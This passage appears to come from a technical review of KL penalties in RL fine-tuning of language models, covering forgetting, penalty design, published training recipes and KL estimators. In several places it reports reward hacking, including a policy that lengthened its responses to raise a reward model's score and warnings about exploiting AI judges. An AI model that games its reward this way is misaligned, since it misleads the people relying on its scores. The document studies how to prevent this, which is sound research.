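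That difference is tiny in reverse KL. In the earlier example with answers A and B, a policy that always answers A is only about 0.1 nats farther from the reference policy than the filtered model is. A policy trained with RL can therefore stay about as close to its starting point as a perfect policy can, and still lose nearly all its variety on the training prompts. This may be why some experiments find that RL preserves a model's other abilities while others find that it causes collapse.

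### GRPO with and without the penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the penalty helps preserve earlier capabilities in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice general knowledge (MMLU), and combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then tested each model on the other two tasks, competition mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. The table shows results for the larger models in percentage points. "Drop" is the average decrease in score on tasks outside training, so a negative drop is an improvement. The supervised runs used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as training data, and GRPO used β = 0.05.

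| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

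With β set to 0, GRPO learned about as much and forgot about as little as it did with the penalty, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval, where the two settings gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. GRPO also forgot most for this combination in the table, so the penalty may start to matter when RL would otherwise cause some forgetting. Clipping could not have substituted for the penalty, because the team updated the policy immediately after sampling, which makes clipping inactive.

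Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had. Across their two smallest models, all three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between forward KL and the drop in earlier capabilities was 0.52. One Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a KL of only 3.0, while a Llama model trained by GRPO on Countdown lost nothing at 70.6. KL values were generally much larger on Countdown than on the other tasks, so pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation. But even within a task, a higher KL sometimes came with a smaller drop. After training on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points at a KL of 39.3 and 28.9 points at 48.4.

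*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also starts from the view that the KL of a model's outputs does not fully predict forgetting. In its experiments on science questions, RL preserved more of the original model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly.

### A model with two modes

The finding that RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning seems to conflict with the usual description of forward KL as mass covering and reverse KL as mode seeking. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL from an ideal policy to the model, and RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, so by that description RL should forget more. Chen and colleagues used a simulation with bell curves to explain the conflict. The ideal policy has 75% of its probability in an "old" hump for existing knowledge and 25% in a "new" hump for the task to learn.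 They measured forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old hump.

If the model has only one hump, it starts on the old one and has to leave it to cover the new one. By the time its overlap with the new hump has risen by 0.9, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The larger loss under reverse KL agrees with the usual description.

The results were different for a model with two humps, one starting near the old target and the other some way from the new one. Training with reverse KL moved the second hump to the new target and left the first almost unchanged. Training with forward KL stretched the second hump and also took probability from the first, so 0.12 of the overlap with the old target was lost. Lowering the learning rate for forward KL avoided this loss, but the model then failed to learn the new target. When the second hump started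 farther from its target, the model began to forget under reverse KL as well.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real language models resemble the two-hump case because they already have many separate behaviours, and training can change one without affecting the rest. The simulation illustrates how this could work, but it can't fully explain their results. RL is equivalent to minimising reverse KL from this kind of ideal policy only when β is above zero, yet most of their runs at β = 0 showed just as little forgetting.

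### On-policy data as the cause

Both teams conclude that RL causes less forgetting because it trains on responses the current policy has just produced. An update can then only strengthen or weaken things the policy already does. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the policy towards text it would almost never write.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on chemistry questions with four training methods. Two were on-policy methods, GRPO and a simpler one that trains only on the policy's correct responses. The other two used fixed data, one with correct answers alone and the other with pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The models trained on-policy forgot less and moved less in KL, whether or not their training used incorrect answers. This rules out training on incorrect answers as the reason RL forgets less.

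Chen and colleagues varied how often they collected the training data. Supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers, collected once, led to severe forgetting. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, the model matched or exceeded ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task with little or no forgetting. Collecting answers once per pass takes much less compute than generating them at every step.

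The severe forgetting is surprising because the starting model's correct answers are samples from Shenfeld and colleagues' oracle distribution, which should cause the least forgetting. A likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues collected only five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice. Samples can easily cover ten possible labels, but five long answers are a tiny part of what a language model could write, and a model that learns those answers too closely moves far from the distribution they came from. A smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new task.

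The learning rate may matter more than the source of the data. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) examined distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher model's probabilities for every token. They varied the learning rate, the direction of KL and whether the student or the teacher generated the text. Scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at five times that rate. The source of the text made little difference, though the teacher's text led to slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison on Countdown.

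This weakens the case for on-policy data as a general way to prevent forgetting, but it doesn't invalidate the comparisons with RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method, so a poor choice of rate cannot explain the whole gap. Distillation also gives the student the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token, so the student doesn't have to fit one arbitrary answer. On-policy data may help most when the alternative is to train repeatedly on a few fixed examples.

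### Staying close without a penalty

A policy can end near its starting point even without a KL penalty. When rewards are 0 or 1, it can often reach the maximum reward without moving far. For example, if the starting model solves 40% of the problems, filtering its outputs to keep only correct answers gives a model that solves all of them and is only 0.92 nats away. Moving further would gain no more reward. The GRPO runs that Chen and colleagues measured on IFEval and MMLU ended between 0.4 and 4.1 nats from the start, so a penalty could have prevented little drift in them.

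A learned reward model sets no such limit, because its score can keep rising as the policy drifts. Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised summariser reached a KL divergence of 250 nats. The finding that RL causes little forgetting at β = 0 comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers, so it may not hold for RLHF.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence that on-policy training alone doesn't prevent the loss of earlier capabilities. The team trained Qwen3 models with on-policy RL, first on mathematics and then on chat, where a learned reward model scored the responses. Without a KL penalty in the chat stage, average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 45.9% to 4.1% for the smallest model and from 69.8% to 56.0% for the largest.

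### Penalties computed on earlier prompts

The same team's remedy aims the penalty more precisely. If Z is the policy's probability of a correct response and Z_ref is the reference policy's, forward KL splits into three parts:

KL(π_ref‖π) = KL(Z_ref‖Z) + Z_ref KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − Z_ref) KL(π_ref⁻‖π⁻).

The first part compares how likely the two policies are to answer correctly. The second compares how they distribute probability among correct responses, and the third does the same for incorrect ones. Correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL) keeps only the divergence over correct responses, KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺). A policy that becomes more accurate while keeping its correct solutions in their original proportions has a CoKL of zero, however large its forward KL. CoKL therefore does not penalize the policy for correcting its mistakes.

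The team also changed the prompts on which it computed the penalty. It took 512 prompts from the mathematics stage, recorded eight responses to each from the model before chat training, and computed every penalty on these prompts rather than on the chat prompts. The table gives mathematics accuracy and chat reward, which have different scales.

| Chat training | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
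|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Forward KL and CoKL recovered much of the lost accuracy with little or no loss of chat reward, except that forward KL limited the smallest model's chat reward. The two methods scored nearly the same on mathematics, with forward KL a tenth of a point ahead at 4B. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from continuing to train on the earlier model's answers to earlier prompts, much as PPO-ptx kept training on pretraining text. Removing that part of CoKL from the 1.7B model's training eliminated nearly all the benefit for mathematics.

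Reverse KL helped the two smaller models but left the 4B model far worse at mathematics than training without a penalty did. The 4B model started with a penalty of zero, so the objective did not reward getting worse at mathematics, and the failure probably arose in optimisation. The team used the 1.7B model to choose β = 0.001, the smallest value it tried for reverse KL, so a different value might have worked better at 4B.

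Even a well-targeted penalty protected performance on some math problems much better than on others. For the 4B model, CoKL recovered 83% of the loss on new problems from the same source as the 512 prompts, but only 11% of the loss on olympiad problems. This gap was smaller for the 1.7B model and almost absent for the 0.6B model.

The experiment did not include the usual penalty, reverse KL on the chat prompts, so it can't show how much better the new penalties are. It does show that constraints can preserve abilities that on-policy training alone would lose. Luo and colleagues propose a method that does not need earlier prompts, which can't always be collected. It records which weights moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them.

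### Preparing a policy for later training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after RL, and this later training may use neither a KL penalty nor data from earlier training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRPO, a method that aims to make the policy robust to this later training in advance. FRPO considers every policy within a set KL divergence of the policy being trained, rather than of the reference policy, and maximises the reward of the worst one.

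The worst nearby policy is the one that multiplies each response's probability by exp(−r/λ) and rescales, so it amplifies whatever bad responses remain. After some algebra, the quantity to maximise for each prompt becomes

−λ log E[ exp(−r/λ) ],

where a smaller λ gives more weight to low rewards. Suppose one policy always earns 0.7, while another earns 1 on 80% of its responses and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.8. At λ = 0.5, however, the formula gives 0.70 for the first and 0.59 for the second, so FRPO prefers the consistent policy.

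In the main test outside safety, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with either GRPO or FRPO. Both versions scored 73.0% on MATH-500. The team then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train both on 25,000 programming examples. The GRPO model's mathematics score fell to 42.3% and the FRPO model's to 64.5%, although their programming scores were about the same (62.5% and 62.4%). The 64.5% is for the best λ, but every setting from 0.1 to 4 beat GRPO by at least 11 points.

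FRPO also helped models keep refusing harmful requests after later fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics. Across 48 combinations of data and settings, it preserved the safety reward better than GRPO at similar KL divergences from the model before fine-tuning. How much a model forgets therefore depends on its starting policy as well as on how far fine-tuning moves it.

FRPO keeps the usual penalty towards the reference policy as a separate term. When Sabbaghi and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight, β, FRPO produced policies that were more robust to later fine-tuning. A strong penalty during RL can therefore make a model more likely to forget afterwards, if the penalty prevents training from reaching a more robust policy.

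## How current training recipes use the penalty or leave it out

OpenAI's early RLHF projects all used a KL penalty. Developers who published recipes in 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether to use one, and the type of reward explains much of the disagreement. Many leave the penalty out when a program checks the answer, and some also leave it out when a reward model supplies the score.

### Who keeps the penalty

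DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, trains with GRPO and puts the penalty in the training loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) traces this placement from the original GRPO method to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain. The developers found that a fairly weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

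The next model adds a different use of KL. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the team trains separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding, with GRPO settings close to those of earlier models. It then trains a single student on the specialists' probabilities by minimising

Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i),

where π_i is specialist i and w_i is its weight. The student writes the responses itself, and more than ten specialists serve as teachers. This stage replaces RL on a mixture of tasks, which the developers say often degrades performance. Mathematically it resembles penalised RL, which amounts to minimising the reverse KL from the best penalised policy. Here trained specialists take the place of that policy, so the student stays near the original model only if the specialists did.

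Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives its name to another variant. As *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* sets it out, each round of training minimises the average of

( (1/η) log[ π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ] − r(x,y) + b )²

over responses from π_t, the policy at the start of the round. The baseline b stands for a typical reward, and η is a constant. Expanding the square and multiplying by η/2 gives

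−(r − b) log(π/π_t) + (1/2η) ( log(π/π_t) )² + a constant.

The term with r − b raises the probability of responses with rewards above the baseline. The squared term penalises drift from π_t, and 1/η sets the strength of this penalty, as β does for the KL penalty. Because π_t changes every round, the squared term, like PPO's clipping, does not limit the total distance from the starting model.

Some smaller projects still use the penalty in its traditional form. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, penalises divergence from the model produced by its previous training stage, with β = 0.1, to prevent over-optimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, measures drift from its fine-tuned model. The paper lists the dangers as degraded language, drifting format and "exploitative outputs".

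Other recipes have no penalty. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops it to let the model explore more and to save memory. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two families of open models, as recent examples of training on rule-based rewards without it. The objective in *rStar2-Agent* (2025), which rewards correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, has no KL term either. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty to save memory. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, omit it even in RLHF.

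A paper's objective can include the KL penalty even when training doesn't use it. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the usual KL term in its objective but lists β as 0.0, which removes the term.

| Recipe | KL penalty | Measured against | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kept, in the loss | Reference policy | Part of the GRPO method |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Kept; weak or absent for some domains | Reference policy | Domains benefit from different strengths |
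| *DeepSeek-V4*, final stage | Reverse KL is the whole objective | More than ten specialists | Merging skills without degrading them |
| Kimi objective | Kept, with coefficient 1/η | Policy at the start of each round | Limits the change per round |
| *ReviewGuard* | β = 0.1 | Model from the previous stage | Over-optimisation |
| *CatalyticMLLM* | Kept | Fine-tuned model | Language, format and exploits |
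| DAPO | None | – | Exploration and memory |
| GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 | None with rule-based rewards | – | Slower training, doubtful benefit |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | – | Memory |
| *rStar2-Agent* | None | – | – |
| *DeepTool* | β = 0.0 | – | – |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | None at any stage | – | Simpler objective, accurate reward model |

### Reasons for leaving it out

When the reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known one, the policy has little to exploit. If the main purpose of the penalty is to keep a reward model accurate, it is of little use here. Ackermann and colleagues accept this for rule-based rewards but warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when a reward model or an AI judge gives the score. Their comparisons on school mathematics, described earlier, fit this view.

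Reasoning models also write very long responses, and KL adds up over tokens. If the policy has drifted by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the KL divergence over a 10,000-token response is 500 nats. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 10, while a correct answer may earn a reward of only 1. Even at β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.5.

This argument is more about what training does in practice than what the task requires. If the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that keeps only that model's correct responses has a KL divergence of just 6.9 nats from it, which gives a penalty of 0.14 at β = 0.02. But gradient updates also change phrasing and other habits that don't affect correctness, and the penalty applies to those changes too. A developer who wants the model to adopt a new style of reasoning may not want to penalize it at each token.

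The penalty requires keeping a frozen reference model in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a reference model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, and it has to process every response that the policy writes. *Aryabhata 2* used two H100 GPUs, which did not have enough memory for both the policy and the reference model. That is a good reason to leave out the penalty, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would have helped.

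### Nemotron-Cascade

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade recipe omits the penalty even though it uses a learned reward model, the setting where the theoretical case for keeping it is strongest. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they applied RLHF, followed by separate RL stages for instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. They took one gradient step per batch, so clipping did not slow the policy's changes either.

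Several other choices made reward hacking less likely. The reward model had 72 billion parameters, far more than the policy. The RLHF prompts came from the reward model's training data, because prompts outside that data often made training unstable. The team removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, since a program could check the answers more reliably than the reward model could score them. When the team left mathematics in, the score on AIME 2025 fell by 2%. If a response to an English prompt contained words from another language, its reward was set 10 below the lowest score in the batch.

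In earlier experiments, the team had used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and RLHF tended to break down. Wang and colleagues list three remedies that they found effective:

1. A KL penalty towards the frozen starting model, with β = 0.001.
2. Averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses. With the more usual token-level loss, a response of 9,000 tokens has nine times the weight of one with 1,000 tokens. With the sequence-level loss, they count equally.
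3. Reward shaping, which standardises the rewards within each group of responses and then squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1, so that an extreme score can't dominate an update.

The next table shows results with the 7B reward model, all at β = 0.001. The policy was AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, an earlier reasoning model. "Step" is the training step at which each run reached its best checkpoint before breaking down. ArenaHard tests responses to difficult chat prompts, and its style-controlled version corrects for features such as length. LiveCodeBench (LCB) tests programming.

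| Measure | Token-level loss | Sequence-level loss | Sequence-level loss and reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 350 | 550 | 950 |
| ArenaHard | 46.63 | 48.71 | 50.78 |
| ArenaHard, style-controlled | 43.05 | 46.60 | 45.76 |
| LCB v5 | 50.81 | 50.13 | 50.76 |
| LCB v6 | 47.47 | 47.38 | 47.96 |
| AIME 2024 | 64.58 | 65.99 | 65.05 |
| AIME 2025 | 52.55 | 53.23 | 51.20 |

All three runs used the same penalty, so the increase from 350 to 950 steps came from the other two remedies. Wang and colleagues observed during development that the penalty itself helps when RLHF breaks down early, but they didn't publish a comparison, and the table doesn't include a run at β = 0. Their figures do show that a penalty of this size was not enough on its own.

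They used the 72B reward model to compare training with all three remedies to training with none. This time the policy was their own 8B model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Measure | All three remedies (β = 0.001) | No remedies (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 500 | 600 |
| ArenaHard | 90.03 | 91.04 |
| ArenaHard, style-controlled | 89.11 | 89.37 |
| LCB v5 | 68.59 | 68.46 |
| LCB v6 | 65.66 | 65.86 |
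| AIME 2024 | 86.20 | 86.33 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.80 | 75.03 |

The run without the remedies did about as well on every test, and slightly better on most. Three things changed at once, so the penalty could have helped while another remedy did harm, but the simpler explanation is that none of them mattered much here. Wang and colleagues treat the remedies as options for when training looks unstable.

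The two tables also use different policies, so they can't show by themselves that the larger reward model made the difference. The team got better evidence from a separate experiment that trained the same policy against reward models of different sizes. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its score partly by writing longer responses. With the 72B model, response lengths were much more stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3% higher.

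The recipe also provides some evidence on capability loss. The last stage of RL raised software engineering scores, its target, by 3.5 to 5.6 points. Scores on other tests moved by about a point or less, apart from a gain of 2.7 points on one test of instruction following. Wang and colleagues attribute this stability to on-policy training, rewards that mostly agree across domains, and the order of the stages, from general to specialised skills.

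RLHF did lower the score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following. The team attributes the drop to an overlap between the RLHF and IFEval prompts, combined with a reward model whose preferences can conflict with strict instructions. The usual KL penalty might have helped, because it applies most directly to prompts like those in training. The team instead repaired the damage with the next stage of RL.

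### How much a recipe proves

The 14B Nemotron-Cascade model was trained without a KL penalty at any stage of its RL, including RLHF. It solved 89.7% of AIME 2024 problems and reached a silver-medal score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. So a developer can train a strong reasoning model without the penalty.

It is hard to infer the penalty's effect from a recipe, because developers change many settings between models and seldom train a second full-size model to test one of them. Teams that omit the penalty often have something else that limits the damage, such as a reliable checker or a very large reward model, and a team without these could get a worse result by omitting it. Recipes that keep the penalty are also weak evidence of its effect. *ReviewGuard* and *CatalyticMLLM* give sensible reasons for including it, but those reasons don't show that it worked.

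Developers also tend to report the scores they are trying to improve. The main results for Nemotron-Cascade are average single-attempt accuracies, so readers cannot tell from them whether the policy has lost most of its alternative solutions. A recipe can therefore look successful despite considerable policy collapse.

### How training code estimates KL

Even when a recipe includes the penalty, the code may not apply the one that the theory describes. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so the code estimates KL from the responses it has sampled. If ρ = π_ref/π is the ratio of a token's probabilities under the two models, two common estimates are

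K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

Both equal the reverse KL when averaged over the policy's samples, because ρ averages to 1. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO uses K3 because it varies less from sample to sample and is never negative.

Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT did with K1, or add it to the loss, as in GRPO. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number attached to a response, and training changes how often the policy produces that response. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself, and the resulting gradient doesn't account for how changing the weights also changes which responses the policy will sample.

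This omission can remove the penalty altogether. The reference policy's probabilities don't depend on the weights being trained, so the gradient of K1 for a response y is just the gradient of log π(y). Its average over the policy's own samples is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Whatever the value of β, K1 in the loss exerts no average pull towards the reference policy. It only adds noise.

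The earlier example with two responses illustrates the other combinations. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy now gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The true reverse KL rises at a rate of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 as A's probability increases, so a correct penalty pushes A's probability down with a strength of 2.20. The table lists the average push from each combination for comparison, along with what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models on-policy.

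| Estimate and placement | Average push on A towards 0.5 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Broke down |

Using K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The policy produces B too rarely, so a correct penalty should encourage B. K1 does this because its penalty for B is negative (−1.61). K3 can't be negative, and its penalty is 2.39 for B but only 0.14 for A, so training makes B even rarer.

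GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. This pushes the policy in the right direction, but the average gradient is that of forward KL at each token, computed on responses sampled from the policy. An InstructGPT-style run and a GRPO run with the same β therefore apply different penalties. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, and in the example the two pushes sum to 2.20 (with rounding).

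The formula in *CatalyticMLLM* puts K1, averaged over the tokens of each response, directly in the loss. If the training code differentiates the formula as printed, the reference policy disappears from the gradient, so the term can't keep the model close to that policy. *CatalyticMLLM* still says the term limits drift and makes training more stable.

DeepSeek found a practical problem with K3 as well. If a sampled token has a probability of 0.0001 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference policy, K3 in the loss pushes that token's probability up with a weight of ρ − 1 = 999. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that such updates are noisy and that the noise accumulates and lowers sample quality. DeepSeek multiplies K3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the data. For a fresh sample, the weight then becomes ln 1000, or 6.9, which matches the gradient of reverse KL at that token.

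Another fix is the squared estimate, K2 = ½(log ρ)², which the Kimi objective uses to measure drift. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for on-policy samples, although its value is a biased estimate of KL. The paper therefore combines K3's value with K2's gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trains models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, and reports that K2 was the estimate that kept training stable on Sudoku puzzles.

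### Tests of the estimates

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With K3 in the reward, training broke down partially or completely at every β. With K1 in the loss, most of the Llama runs and some of the Qwen runs became unstable. The stable K1 runs performed much like runs without a penalty, as expected from the derivation.

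Of the two stable choices, K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, it raised Qwen's scores by a relative 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on those sciences. In another test with Qwen, adding either estimate to both the reward and the loss also gave better results than using K3 in the loss alone.

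These comparisons hold β fixed, but the strength of the penalty may still differ. In the two-response example, K3 in the loss pushes twice as hard as K1 in the reward. Both methods did better at lower values of β, so K3 may have done worse partly because it was the stronger penalty. Consistent with this, forward KL from the starting model stayed lower with K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues say that this measurement doesn't directly explain the difference in performance.

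Computing the penalty's gradient correctly doesn't guarantee that the penalty helps. When the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did best. This agrees with DeepSeek's experience in mathematics. Unlike most evidence from training recipes, it comes from runs that differed only in the penalty.

The penalty was more useful when the training data were out of date. Large projects often generate responses on some machines while updating the model on others, so the policy learns from responses generated by an older version of itself. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown number puzzles with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, at a β of only 0.005. A Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics with a delay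 of 10 showed the same pattern. None of the four combinations has an exactly correct gradient with old data, so the benefit doesn't depend on an exact estimate.

This benefit may not require a frozen reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tests GRPO on models trained from scratch, which had no earlier abilities to protect. The penalty, with β = 0.04, measured drift from the policy that had generated the current data. Without it, GRPO's error grew during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a more selective way to handle old data, which skips a response if it scored below its group's average and the policy has moved too far from the version that generated it.
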